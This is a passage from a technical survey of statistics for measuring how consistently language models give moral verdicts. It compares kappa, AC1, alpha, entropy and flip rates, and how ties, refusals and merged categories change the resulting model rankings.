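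Other researchers prefer raw agreement or a simple rescaling of it. Hejabi and colleagues dropped Fleiss' kappa from their study of rephrased questions because of the paradox and reported raw agreement instead. They also reported accuracy to catch models that give every question the same label, but accuracy can't be measured on dilemmas without an answer key.

Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, also reject Cohen's kappa because it drops sharply when base rates are skewed. They asked two people whether the answers in each of 200 pairs were equivalent in substance. The two agreed on 92% of the pairs, and Zhao and colleagues report an AC1 of 0.918 and a prevalence-adjusted kappa of 0.84. The adjusted kappa is twice the raw agreement, minus one, which is the Brennan-Prediger coefficient for two categories. Both people judged 183 of the pairs equivalent,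 but they agreed on only one of the other 17. A kappa calculated with pooled base rates would be below 0.1. The high scores are good evidence that most pairs were equivalent, but not that the two people could identify the pairs that weren't.

The Brennan-Prediger coefficient is easier to justify when the labels have no fixed meaning across dilemmas, as in MoralChoice. Swapping the labels in half of Model A's dilemmas would raise its kappa from −0.01 to 0.96 but leave its Brennan-Prediger score at 0.96. This problem doesn't arise with fixed verdicts such as "permissible" and "wrong".

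### The defence of kappa

Kappa's defenders instead judge reliability by whether ratings distinguish between cases, which requires cases that differ. Moons and Vandervieren cite a reply to Gwet's position from Kraemer and colleagues, who wrote in 2002 that high reliability is very hard to achieve with any measure in a very homogeneous population. Krippendorff relies on the same idea when he interprets an alpha of zero to mean that the observers cannot tell the units apart.

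On this view, Gwet's example of the two accurate raters is no paradox. When 99% of people have the trait, raters who are wrong 5% of the time produce far more mistaken negatives than correct ones. Their ratings therefore give little information about who lacks the trait, and the low kappa reflects this.

A low kappa may still mean either that the model can't distinguish the cases or that the researcher gave it too few different cases to find out. Model A answered "wrong" only ten times, which is too few to support a strong conclusion about how it uses that verdict.

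Vach and Gerke's main criticism of AC1 is that its formula for expected agreement, $2p(1-p)$, is the probability that two independent raters with the same base rate disagree. A more skewed base rate makes chance agreement more likely but lowers $2p(1-p)$, which raises AC1. At a constant flip rate of 5%, AC1 rises from 0.90 to 0.95 as the base rate goes from 50% to 97%, while the Brennan-Prediger coefficient stays at 0.90. In Vach and Gerke's worst case, where two raters each say yes 90% of the time and disagree as often as possible, AC1 is 0.76 and kappa is −0.11.

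Gwet's estimate of guessing is also implausible for Model B. Because B's verdicts are evenly split, the formula implies that every pair of its answers involves a guess, although B gave the same answer ten times in a row on 90 of the 100 dilemmas. The estimate for Model A is 4%. Gwet reasons that an even spread of ratings suggests guessing if the trait is very rare or very common. But a researcher can produce an even spread by choosing as many wrong actions as permissible ones for the test.

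Gwet also argues that AC1 has less bias than its competitors. Vach and Gerke reply that this comparison uses a "true" value defined within AC1's own framework, so AC1 naturally comes closest to it. They leave open whether AC1 could be useful with its own verbal scale, but they object to using Landis and Koch's labels for it. They describe pressure to switch to AC1 and keep the labels as "whitewashing the deficits of binary assessment rules". *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues, 2013), which Gwet co-authored, applied the labels to AC1, and many others followed. *Mechanical axis image quality of the EOS imaging system*, a medical imaging study from 2026, still applies kappa's thresholds to AC1.

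The two sides would disagree about a program that ignores the dilemma and prints "permissible" at random 99% of the time. Its expected kappa is zero, while its AC1 is 0.98, the same as Model A's. The high AC1 should seem absurd to anyone who wants to know whether the answers depend on the dilemma. It is reasonable for someone who only wants to know whether the answer will change, because the program repeats its answer 98% of the time.

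For that second purpose, however, raw agreement is easier to understand than AC1 and needs no assumption about guessing. With two verdicts, AC1 also adds no information, because it can be calculated from raw agreement and the base rate.

Corrected entropy, like kappa, ranks Model B first. Once the small-sample bias in Model A's 0.42 is removed, corrected entropy nearly matches kappa for both models. Model A's low result therefore doesn't depend on how kappa defines chance agreement, since it appears whenever a score compares the variation within dilemmas with the variation in the whole table.

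### The constant judge

A judge that answers "permissible" to everything is the simplest test of both positions. Its flip rate and entropy are zero, and its Brennan-Prediger coefficient and AC1 are 1. Kappa, alpha and corrected entropy are undefined, because each formula gives zero divided by zero.

Some studies report an undefined coefficient as 1. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's audit, both reviewers judged that every rewritten post kept the moral conflict intact. The published table leaves kappa blank for this question but gives alpha as 1.00. The averages over the five questions are 0.07 for kappa and 0.24 for alpha, but the average alpha would be 0.05 without the undefined value.

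No value of kappa would be a natural choice for the constant judge. If the judge gives 1,000 answers, ten per dilemma, and one of them changes to "wrong", kappa is −0.001. If all ten answers to one dilemma change instead, kappa is 1. Both tables are almost identical to the constant judge's, so kappa doesn't approach a single value as a judge becomes constant.

Leaving kappa undefined is more honest than scoring the judge as perfect or worthless. The judge repeats its answers perfectly, but they provide no evidence that it distinguishes between dilemmas. It may have correctly judged 100 descriptions of harmless behaviour, or it may give the same answer to a description of murder. A researcher can test this by adding some plainly wrong actions. If the judge still answers "permissible" every time, kappa remains undefined, but its answers about the added actions are clearly mistaken.

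### Does the skew come from the model or the dilemmas?

A verdict table doesn't show why one verdict is common. In medicine, the frequency of a disease depends on the patients, and *A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient* (1988) discusses how strongly kappa depends on that frequency. In a test of moral consistency, the researcher chooses the cases and can change kappa by choosing different ones.

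Suppose a researcher adds 400 dilemmas to Model C's balanced set of 100, and the model answers "permissible" nine times and "wrong" once on each new dilemma. Its answers are as noisy as before, but its kappa drops from 0.60 to 0.32.

Adding one-sided dilemmas can also raise kappa. If Model B answers "permissible" all ten times on each of the 400 new dilemmas, its kappa rises from 0.89 to 0.94, even though 90% of its answers are now "permissible". Adding dilemmas with unanimous "permissible" verdicts never lowers kappa, because they add no stray "wrong" answers. Skewed base rates alone therefore do not make kappa low. Kappa falls when noise on dilemmas that usually get the common verdict produces many of the rare verdicts. In Model C's enlarged set, half of the "wrong" answers come from dilemmas that the model usually calls permissible.

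Whether 0.60 or 0.32 describes Model C better depends on what people ask it. If most users bring dilemmas that it usually labels permissible, as in the enlarged set, half of the warnings they get are noise. If the 400 extra dilemmas were included only because they were easy to collect, the lower figure reflects the researcher's sources more than the model's use.

*The meaning of kappa* (1996) reaches a similar conclusion about the consistency of a single rater using two categories. It argues that choosing properly between chance-corrected coefficients requires considering how the observations came about. It adds that naive use of Cohen's kappa can greatly overestimate agreement beyond chance, whereas the usual complaint is that kappa underestimates it.

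Giving every model the same dilemmas removes part of the uncertainty. If Models A and B had judged the same 100 dilemmas, the difference between their base rates would have to come from the models. It would still be unclear which had the better standard, since A might be too lenient or B too harsh. Pairs of dilemmas that differ in one decisive fact would help, such as the same lie told once to protect a friend and once to rob them. A model that responds to that fact has to use both verdicts, so a base rate near 99% on such a set would be hard to attribute to the dilemmas.

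## Many answer options, refusals and ties

Models A to D choose between two verdicts, while the models that judged the Reddit posts chose among five. A longer list of options can change a consistency score even when the answers stay the same. Suppose a model splits its answers evenly between "permissible" and "wrong" on every dilemma, and the researcher then adds three options that it never picks. Over a long run of answers, the scores are:

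| Score | Two options | Five options |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise flip rate | 50% | 50% |
| Minority share | 50% | 50% |
| Item entropy | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0 | 0 |
| Normalized entropy | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| Brennan-Prediger | 0 | 0.375 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0 | 0.43 |

The last three scores change because their formulas contain the number of options. Going from two options to five raises the maximum entropy from 1 to 2.32 bits and lowers the agreement that the Brennan-Prediger coefficient attributes to chance from 50% to 20%. Readers may not recognise this coefficient because, as *Another Look at Inter-Rater Agreement* (1986) notes, it has reappeared in many forms.

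Unused options don't affect Fleiss' kappa, because their base rates are zero, but they lower the highest normalized entropy a model can reach. In two of the structured prompts that van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested, models chose "no verdict" for only 0.2% and 2.0% of the unaltered posts. A model that never chose it would have a normalized entropy of at most about 0.86, even if it picked at random among the other four options.

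### Ceilings that rise with the number of options

When a model uses the extra options, most scores can go higher. If it spreads its answers evenly over all of them, its pairwise flip rate is 50% with two options, 67% with three and 80% with five, and its entropy is 1, 1.58 and 2.32 bits respectively. For this reason, *Assessing agreement on classification tasks* warns that raw agreement figures are not comparable across different numbers of categories. Question-form consistency can become negative. If three wordings produce three different verdicts, the divergence is 1.58 bits and the score is −0.58. Scherrer and colleagues avoided this because their scenarios offered only two actions.

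Moore and colleagues compared results with and without a third option, which let the models abstain. The models' raw divergence didn't change significantly, but as a percentage of its maximum, it made nearly all of them look slightly more consistent when they could abstain. The division alone could produce this result. The maximum is about 0.46 with two labels and about 0.56 with three, so a divergence of 0.20 falls from 43% to 36% of the maximum when the third label is added. If a model seldom abstains, its practical maximum stays near 0.46 and the improvement is an artefact.

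The number of options can also determine the number of repeats. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) asked 41 open-weight models each multiple-choice question once for every rotation of its options, so each model answered a two-option question twice and a ten-option question ten times. The paper counts a flip when the content of the chosen option changes. A model that answers "A" under every rotation therefore flips, because "A" stands for a different option each time.

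Their flip rate is an any-flip rate, so a model that independently departs from its usual answer 5% of the time would flip on 9.5% of questions with two options and 40% with ten. Ok and colleagues also derive an upper limit. Every question that flips has at least one wrong answer, so the flip rate can't exceed the error rate times the number of options. The same reasoning works without an answer key if we replace the error rate with the minority share and the number of options with the number of repeats. With a minority share of 5%, the any-flip rate can be at most 10% with two repeats and 50% with ten.

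### Merging verdicts

Merging some of the verdicts a model can choose from never raises a flip rate or an item entropy, because it can only turn differing answers into matching ones. But it may lower one model's score far more than another's.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva sort the verdicts into two groups: "narrator" and "everyone", which blame the narrator, and "other party" and "no one", which don't. Of the flips that followed rewriting, 42% stayed within a group, but the share was 72% for GPT-4.1 and 22% for Qwen2.5 72B. The researchers link Qwen's low share to its sparse use of intermediate verdicts. A model that only gives the verdicts "narrator" and "other party" changes groups every time it flips.

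The paper doesn't publish flip rates for merged verdicts, so the last column below is an estimate from its other figures. The overall rates are averages over the eleven kinds of rewrite. The same method gives 12.4% for all four models together, which matches the published rate.

| Model | Flip rate, five verdicts | Share of flips that changed the narrator's blame | Estimated flip rate, two verdicts |
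|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 11.7% | 28% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.0% | 78% | 10.2% |

The estimates are rough, partly because "no verdict" belongs to neither group. Still, two models that look almost equally steady with five verdicts differ by a factor of three when the verdicts are merged into two groups. Someone who asks "was I in the wrong?" has good reason to prefer the merged figures, but the other person in the quarrel might not, because merging hides a change from "narrator" to "everyone", which adds blame for that person.

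Merging categories also removes some sorting errors. The two people who sorted the models' free-text advice agreed on 66.1% of replies when they used five categories and 88.7% when these were merged into two. Cohen's kappa rose from 0.57 to 0.76. Many of their disagreements were about whether a reply blamed the narrator alone or everyone.

Merging answer options can also lower kappa. Suppose a model always answers "everyone" on 40 dilemmas and "narrator" on another 40, and splits evenly between "narrator" and "other party" on the remaining 20. If "everyone" and "narrator" are merged, the long-run pairwise flip rate stays at 10%, but kappa drops from 0.83 to 0.44 because the merger removes a distinction that the model draws reliably and leaves 90% of its answers in one category.

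### Distances between verdicts

Graded distances are a compromise between counting every change equally and ignoring some changes. The researcher gives each pair of verdicts a distance, from 0 for identical verdicts to 1 for the most different ones. The pairwise flip rate becomes the average distance between two repeats, and alpha compares that average with the average distance in the whole table.

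Weighted kappa works the same way for two raters but uses each rater's own base rates. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), two model judges sorted answers as misaligned, neutral or aligned, and their weighted kappa was 0.651. A disagreement between misaligned and aligned counts twice as much as one between misaligned and neutral if the weights are proportional to the number of steps between labels, and four times as much if they are proportional to the square of that number.

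Other studies use an ordinal version of alpha, which needs only a ranking of the categories. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) reports an ordinal alpha of 0.948 across ten repeated ratings of 500 items for signs of coordination between sellers. Haldar and Hockenmaier used ordinal distances for ratings of summaries and for choices between two conversations.

Krippendorff's ordinal distances make models harder to compare, because the distance between two categories depends on how many of a model's answers fall in or between them. Suppose a model answers "permissible" 800 times, "it depends" 100 times and "wrong" 100 times. A switch between "permissible" and "it depends" then counts about 20 times as much as one between "it depends" and "wrong". For a model with 450, 100 and 450 answers, the two switches count equally. Fixed distances give each switch the same weight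 for every model.

The Reddit verdicts can't be ranked on a single scale, but each one blames the narrator, the other party, both or neither. Counting half a point for each party whose blame differs between two verdicts gives the following distances.

| Change of verdict | All changes equal | Narrator's blame only | Both parties' blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrator ↔ everyone | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Other party ↔ no one | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
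| Narrator ↔ no one | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Other party ↔ everyone | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Narrator ↔ other party | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Everyone ↔ no one | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the distances in the last column, GPT-4.1's flip rate of 11.7% becomes an average distance of 5.9% to 7.5%, and Qwen's 13.0% becomes 6.5% to 11.6%. The exact values depend on how many flips changed the blame assigned to both parties, which can't be worked out from the published shares.

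Choosing distances means making a moral judgment about which verdicts are close together. The table places "everyone is at fault" equally near to "the narrator is at fault" and "the other party is at fault", but someone who thinks that a person's share of blame shrinks when others are guilty too might disagree. "No verdict" has no obvious position. A distance is also the same in both directions, so it can't reflect the view that wrongly condemning someone is worse than wrongly clearing them.

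### Split votes

Researchers use the word "tie" for a split vote, for an answer option such as "both", and for equal ratings on a scale. A split vote leaves a dilemma without a modal verdict, which is a problem when a study needs that verdict as a reference for counting flips after rewording. The pairwise flip rate, any-flip rate, entropy and kappa don't use the modal verdict, and the minority share is the same whichever tied verdict one treats as modal.

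Model D, with 60 unanimous dilemmas and 40 that split 5 to 5, shows how much can depend on the solution. Suppose a researcher rewords each dilemma and collects one new answer. The rewording may have no effect, or it may make the model answer "permissible" every time on the 40 split dilemmas. The expected baseline flip rates are:

| Treatment of the 40 split dilemmas | Rewording has no effect | Rewording pushes them to "permissible" |
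|---|---|---|
| Exclude them | 0% | 0% |
| Choose the reference at random | 20% | 20% |
| Always use "permissible" | 20% | 0% |
| Always use "wrong" | 20% | 40% |

Excluding ties removes the least stable dilemmas and makes Model D look perfectly consistent. If the researcher also drops these dilemmas from the other scores, the pairwise flip rate and entropy fall to zero and kappa rises from 0.56 to 1. Breaking ties at random keeps the noise in the score but doesn't show whether rewording pushes the model toward one answer. A fixed tie-breaking rule can hide or exaggerate such a push, depending on which answer each favors. Comparing the full distributions of answers works better. On the split dilemmas, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the answers to the original and new wordings is 0 if rewording has no effect and 0.31 bits if it pushes every answer to "permissible".

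How a study handles split votes hardly matters when they are rare. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva excluded 40 posts for three-way splits. Including them would have raised the overall flip rate by only about one percentage point, even if every judgment of those posts had flipped after rewriting. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which uses model judges to compare two candidate answers, always gives exact ties to the rejected candidate. These ties made up 0.15% of judgments.

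An odd number of repeats prevents ties when there are two answer options, but not when there are three or more, since five answers can split 2, 2 and 1.

### "Both", "neither" and "tie" as answers

An option meaning "both" or "neither" counts as a verdict like any other, and adding it raises the ceilings on scores such as the minority share. With $k$ options, the most common verdict must receive at least $1/k$ of the answers, so the minority share can be at most $1-1/k$. This maximum is one half with two options and two thirds with three.

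Yagubyan let judges choose answer A, answer B or a tie, but compared their minority shares with a random baseline of 50%. On one reasoning task, GPT-4.1-mini had a minority share of 56%, which Yagubyan describes as worse than a fair 50/50 split. A share above 50% is possible only with more than two outcomes, and here the most common outcome must have come up in 22 of the 50 trials. A judge that chose among three outcomes at random would have a minority share of 67% in the long run and about 60% over 50 trials. GPT-4.1-mini's answers on this task were therefore close to random, but no worse.

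Researchers also have to decide how far a tie is from the other answers. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) treats a tie as a third category in Fleiss' kappa, so a change from "A wins" to "tie" counts as much disagreement as a change from "A wins" to "B wins". Haldar and Hockenmaier place ties between the two choices, so a change to a tie counts as less. That placement may not be justified for moral dilemmas, because "both actions are permissible" and "both actions are wrong" are different verdicts even though neither favours one action over the other.

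Recording a tie can also conceal a flip. Suppose a researcher asks every question with the options in both orders and records a tie whenever the two answers conflict. A model that always picks the first option would get a tie on every dilemma and so appear perfectly consistent.

### Equal ratings on a scale

Some studies ask a model to rate each action separately and infer that it prefers the one with the higher rating. They can't infer a preference when the ratings are equal, which can be very common. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge used only about 20 distinct values on a scale from 0 to 100 and gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs. When the researchers asked GPT-5 to compare two answers directly, it almost always chose one, although the prompt allowed a tie.

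Equal ratings may hide a real preference, or a direct comparison may create one. That paper found that direct comparison could substantially improve the choice between two answers, which suggests that the coarse scores had hidden useful information. Yagubyan draws the opposite conclusion from judges that kept picking winners even though the average scores of the two answers differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points on a ten-point scale. Many of those choices changed from one trial to the next. The two findings are compatible, since some small differences are real and others are not. When a moral dilemma has no answer key, a researcher can at least repeat the direct comparison to see whether the same preference returns.

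Excluding equal ratings makes judges look more consistent, just as excluding split votes does. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) compared six model judges on pairs of essays that people had already scored. The two essays had equal human scores in 28.2% of the pairs, and every judge was least consistent on these. GPT-5.4-mini's consistency was 0.62 when the human scores were equal and 0.84 when they differed by at least two points. Weighting the published figures by the number of pairs gives it an overall consistency of about 0.73, which would rise to 0.77 without the equal pairs. Gemma-3-4B's would rise from 0.34 to 0.40. The paper keeps the equal pairs in its main results because equal scores may only mean that the difference was too small for the scale to register.

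### Refusals and unreadable replies

A model may decline to judge a dilemma, a company's filter may block the question, or a reply may express a view in a form that the researcher can't score. These cases are easily mixed up. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* flagged 4.30% of its main trials as refusals and left them unscored. Most of these trials involved two veterinary dilemmas, which the researchers removed from the main comparison. But 118 of the 121 flagged replies from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite engaged with the question and only declined to put a moral judgment on a numeric scale. Of these, 81 were about assisted suicide.

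Suppose another invented model, E, judges 100 dilemmas ten times each. It always answers "permissible" on 40 and always answers "wrong" on another 40. It always refuses on ten more, and on each of the last ten it refuses five times and answers "wrong" five times. The researcher could count refusals as a third verdict or drop them. Scherrer and colleagues drop them, but if no valid answer remains for a scenario and question form, they give each action a probability of 50%. The table below represents that probability as five answers of each kind.

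| Treatment of refusals | Pairwise flip rate | Mean item entropy | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as a verdict | 5.6% | 0.100 bits | 0.91 |
| Drop | 0% | 0 bits | 1.00 |
| Drop, with 50/50 if no answer remains | 5.6% | 0.100 bits | 0.88 |

Dropping refusals makes Model E look perfectly consistent. The other two treatments give the same flip rate and entropy as each other, but they find the inconsistency in different dilemmas. If refusals count as a verdict, the model looks inconsistent on the ten dilemmas where it refused half the time. If missing answers are replaced with a 50/50 split, it looks inconsistent on the ten where it always refused, which is odd because it behaved identically every time.

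Dropping refusals can also leave very few answers. Only 31 of GPT-4o's 100 replies to Himmelreich's original trolley prompt said yes or no. Counting all four categories of reply, the pairwise flip rate is 68% and the entropy is 1.81 bits. Counting only the 31 yes or no replies, they fall to 51% and 0.99 bits. The model looks steadier only because most of its replies have been left out. If a model refused nine times and answered "wrong" once, dropping the refusals would make its answers to that dilemma unanimous.

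The 50/50 rule also affects comparisons between wordings. Suppose a model always chooses the same action under five question forms and always refuses under the sixth. Its question-form consistency is 1 if the researcher drops the sixth form, 0.75 under the 50/50 rule and 0.35 if refusal is treated as a verdict. Scherrer and colleagues used a threshold of 0.6, so whether this model counts as consistent could depend entirely on how refusals are treated.

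Most of the models in their survey rarely refused, but GPT-3.5-turbo, PaLM 2 and three smaller models refused relatively often on the ambiguous scenarios, even though the prompt forbade replies beginning with "I cannot". On the clear-cut scenarios, smaller models sometimes repeated "I cannot" from the prompt and continued with random text. The researchers didn't count these replies as refusals.

Missing answers can be rare overall but common for one kind of question. *Code as a Weapon* (2026) used five model judges to classify 6,675 requests for potentially malicious code or knowledge. One judge's provider blocked 123 of the requests, or 1.8%, but 115 of these came from a single source, where they made up 22% of the requests. The paper computed Fleiss' kappa only for requests with all five answers, which left out more than a fifth of that source's requests. Krippendorff's alpha could have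 included the other four answers to each blocked request.

*Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) adapts a generalised Fleiss' kappa to missing answers too, by letting the number of answers vary from case to case. Neither formula can determine what a missing answer would have been, so both coefficients will be too high if a model refuses mainly on dilemmas that it would otherwise answer inconsistently.

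The same paper warns against pooling raters who had different categories available, because people may classify a case differently when an option is missing. This applies to prompts too. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva removed the list of verdicts and let models give free advice, the share of replies to unaltered posts sorted under "no verdict" rose to 21%. Part of that increase may come from the model that sorted the replies, which put 40% of a sample in this category, while two people put 15% to 19% there.

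## Why two scores can rank the same models in opposite orders

Models C and D gave 1,000 answers each. C is slightly steadier by pairwise flip rate (20.0% against 22.2%), but D is steadier by entropy (0.400 bits against 0.469). Both scores were calculated correctly from the same two verdict tables, so the reversal must come from how the formulas weigh splits between verdicts.

### Averaging over dilemmas

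With two possible verdicts, these scores can't reverse on a single dilemma. The pairwise flip rate, the minority share and entropy all rise as a split gets more even, so a 9 to 1 split does better than an 8 to 2 split on all three. (The any-flip rate treats those two splits as equal.)

Two scores can rank the same models differently when a researcher averages them over dilemmas, because they rise at different rates as answers become more divided. One dissenting answer in ten takes entropy to nearly half its value for an even split, but the minority share to only a fifth. Model C gives a few dissenting answers on every dilemma, so it looks least consistent under a score that rises steeply at the start. Model D's dissenting answers are concentrated in 40 dilemmas, where the steep early rise matters less.

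Suppose we varied the share of dilemmas on which D splits 5 to 5 and kept D unanimous on the rest. The share at which D would tie with C depends on the score.

| Score | Share of evenly split dilemmas that ties with Model C |
|---|---|
| Any-flip rate | 100% |
| Mean item entropy | 47% |
| Pairwise flip rate | 36% |
| Minority share | 20% |

D's share of split dilemmas is 40%, which is below the threshold for entropy but above the one for the pairwise flip rate. If D had 30 split dilemmas instead of 40, it would also beat C on the pairwise flip rate, and C would lead only on the minority share.

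Two scores can rank two models in opposite orders only if the models are fairly close. Suppose each row has ten repeats and two possible verdicts, and express entropy and the pairwise flip rate as percentages of their values for an even split. A row's entropy is then between 1 and 1.30 times its pairwise flip rate, and the same limits hold for averages. These two scores therefore can't rank two models in opposite orders if the models' pairwise flip rates differ by more than a factor of 1.30. The any-flip rate and the minority share can do so for models much further apart, until their minority shares differ by a factor of five.

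Whether two scores can rank models in opposite orders also depends on the number of repeats. With three repeats and two verdicts, all four scores are fixed multiples of one another, so they always rank models the same way. Four repeats are enough for a reversal, because a row can then split 3 to 1 or 2 to 2.

In practice, the gaps between models are often wide enough that different scores rank them in the same order. Normalized entropy over 15 answers and the any-flip rate over three answers give the same ranking for the four models that van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested: GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5 72B, DeepSeek V3.

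A researcher can also reverse a ranking by pooling the answers before computing the score instead of averaging afterwards. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) puts scenarios to models at several levels of escalation and defines a decisiveness score,

$$D=1-\frac{4}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\bar p_j(1-\bar p_j),$$

where $\bar p_j$ is the share of answers that choose one of the two options at level $j$, and $J$ is the number of levels. (This is the Brennan-Prediger coefficient for two options, as it would come out over a long run of answers.) Take a model that always chooses the option at the lower half of the levels and never at the upper half. Its score is 1. A model that chooses the option 90% of the time at every level scores 0.64. If we pooled the levels first, the second model would keep its 0.64, but the first would have an overall share of 50% and a score of 0. The paper averages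 by level for this reason, since a model may have good grounds to change its verdict when a situation escalates.

### Three or more verdicts

When models choose from a longer list of verdicts, two scores can rank them in opposite orders on a single dilemma. Suppose two models judge the same Reddit post ten times each. The first blames the other party seven times and gives each of three other verdicts once. The second blames the narrator five times and the other party five times.

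| Split | Minority share | Pairwise flip rate | Item entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 30% | 53.3% | 1.36 bits |
| 5, 5 | 50% | 55.6% | 1.00 bit |

The first model gives one verdict much more often than any other, which keeps its minority share and pairwise flip rate lower. But its three stray answers are each rare, so they have high surprisal and raise its entropy well above that of the second model, which uses only two verdicts. It is hard to say which model is steadier, because the first gives its main answer more reliably and the second varies between fewer answers.

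Majorization is a mathematical test of whether one distribution is unambiguously more concentrated than another. To apply it, we sort each row's verdict counts from largest to smallest and keep a running total. If one row's running total is never below the other's, and is above it at least once, the first row majorizes the second. A 7 to 3 split has running totals of 7 and 10, and a 5 to 5 split has 5 and 10, so the 7 to 3 split is more concentrated. The 7, 1, 1, 1 split has running totals of 7, 8, 9 and 10. Its total is higher than the 5 to 5 split's after one verdict but lower after two, so neither row majorizes the other.

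One row majorizes another exactly when we can turn the first into the second by moving answers, one at a time, from a more common verdict to a rarer one, with each move narrowing the gap between their counts. Each move raises entropy and the pairwise flip rate, and never lowers the minority share or the any-flip rate. So if one row majorizes another, no score in this group can rank the second as more consistent. If neither row majorizes the other, the ranking may depend on the formula.

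With two verdicts, the running totals can't cross, so the scores ranked single dilemmas the same way in the previous section. The same check works for whole models judged on equal numbers of dilemmas. We can pair each of A's rows with a different row of D's that is no more concentrated, so A beats D on every score of this kind. No such pairing exists for C and D in either direction.

Listing every possible split shows that pairwise flip rate and entropy can first strictly reverse on one dilemma at seven repeats. Up to five repeats, any two different splits are comparable, so no strict reversal can occur. At six, the running totals cross for 4, 1, 1 against 3, 3 and for 3, 1, 1, 1 against 2, 2, 2, but the pairwise flip rates are equal within each pair, although the entropies differ.

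| Repeats | Split | Pairs that differ | Item entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4, 1, 1 | 9 of 15 | 1.25 bits |
| 6 | 3, 3 | 9 of 15 | 1.00 bit |
| 7 | 5, 1, 1 | 11 of 21 | 1.15 bits |
| 7 | 4, 3 | 12 of 21 | 0.99 bits |

Seven answers can split in 15 ways, which gives 105 pairs of splits to compare. Only one other pair reverses, 4, 1, 1, 1 against 3, 2, 2, so such reversals are rare. Averaging is probably the more common cause in real data, because it doesn't require a third verdict or these particular splits.

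### Are consistency and entropy "monotonically related"?

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) assumes that such reversals don't happen. It describes consistency and entropy as "monotonically related", so that high consistency implies low entropy and vice versa. It defines consistency as the share of answers that match the most frequent one, which is one minus the minority share. As an example of a subjective task, Zhang, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 to predict the emoji in a tweet, giving each model every question five times at a temperature of 0.2. More than half of the questions got inconsistent answers.

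For one question and five runs, this is nearly right. The seven possible splits are:

| Split of five answers | Consistency | Item entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 0 bits |
| 4, 1 | 80% | 0.72 bits |
| 3, 2 | 60% | 0.97 bits |
| 3, 1, 1 | 60% | 1.37 bits |
| 2, 2, 1 | 40% | 1.52 bits |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 40% | 1.92 bits |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 20% | 2.32 bits |

With five runs, entropy never falls as consistency falls, but consistency doesn't determine entropy, because two of the consistency values cover two splits each. With six runs, entropy can fall as consistency falls. A 3, 3 split has a lower consistency than a 4, 1, 1 split (50% against 67%) and also a lower entropy.

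The claim also fails for averages, even at five runs, and Zhang and colleagues summarise each model by its average consistency over all questions. Suppose one model splits 4 to 1 on every question. Its average consistency is 80% and its average entropy is 0.72 bits. Suppose another model is unanimous on 45% of the questions and splits 3 to 2 on the rest. Its average consistency is lower, at 78%, but so is its average entropy, at 0.53 bits. The paper's separate finding, that a model can be consistent and wrong, doesn't depend on the claim.

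### Changed verdicts and changed probabilities

Correcting for base rates can also reverse a ranking, as it does for Models A and B, and so can merging verdicts. Rankings can also reverse when one score uses only the model's most likely verdict and the other uses the probability it gives each verdict. Suppose a researcher rewords a dilemma and records the probability the model gives to "permissible" before and after.

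| Probability of "permissible" | Likelier verdict | Jensen-Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 51% → 49% | changes | 0.0003 bits |
| 95% → 85% | stays the same | 0.021 bits |
| 99% → 85% | stays the same | 0.057 bits |

The shift from 99% to 85% changes no verdict but produces almost 200 times as much divergence as the shift that changes one. With the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the ratio is about 155.

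In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) use the middle row to explain why a flip rate can miss a real change. A flip rate records only which side of a decision boundary each distribution falls on. They argue that this loss of information is the problem, rather than averaging, since a mean divergence is also an average. In their experiments, divergences computed for each prompt were far better than flip rates at detecting that an edit had an effect.

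Besides detecting an effect, a score can measure whether the answer a person receives changes. If the model always gives its likelier verdict, the answer changes in the first row but not in the other two. If the model samples its verdict instead, answers before and after the shift from 51% to 49% differ half the time, but so do two answers to the original wording. In the last row, where the shift is from 99% to 85%, answers before and after differ 16% of the time, compared with 2% for two answers to the original wording. A sampled flip rate can therefore reveal the shift in the last row, provided the researcher also measures how often the model's answer changes without any rewording.

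A small study of moral dilemmas found a reversal of this kind. Liang wrote 50 synthetic dilemmas on ten moral themes and put each one into five prompt wrappers, leaving the scenario and the two actions unchanged. A manual check of 20 prompt pairs found the facts and options intact in all of them, though the wrappers could still have changed the emphasis. The main score, which Liang calls moral consistency variance, is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the model's original distribution over the two actions and its distribution under each wrapper. The study also reports how often the decision flipped.

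| Model | Mean divergence | Decisions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, non-reasoning | 0.0014 | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast, non-reasoning | 0.0022 | 0% |
| SmolLM2-360M | 0.0059 | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0227 | 1.2% |

SmolLM2-360M, a very small open model, had about a quarter of Gemini's divergence but flipped 24 times as often. With 50 dilemmas and five wrappers, each model had 250 comparisons, so the rates correspond to 73 flips for SmolLM2 and three for Gemini.

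SmolLM2's two figures are consistent only if it was close to indifferent on many of the dilemmas. The divergence between two distributions over two options, in nats, is at least twice the square of the change in probability (Pinsker's inequality). Even if all of SmolLM2's divergence came from the 73 comparisons that flipped, the typical change in probability on those would be at most about ten percentage points. A flip has to cross 50%, so the original probabilities on these comparisons must typically have been within about ten points of it. The wrappers therefore flipped the model's decisions while changing its probabilities only slightly.

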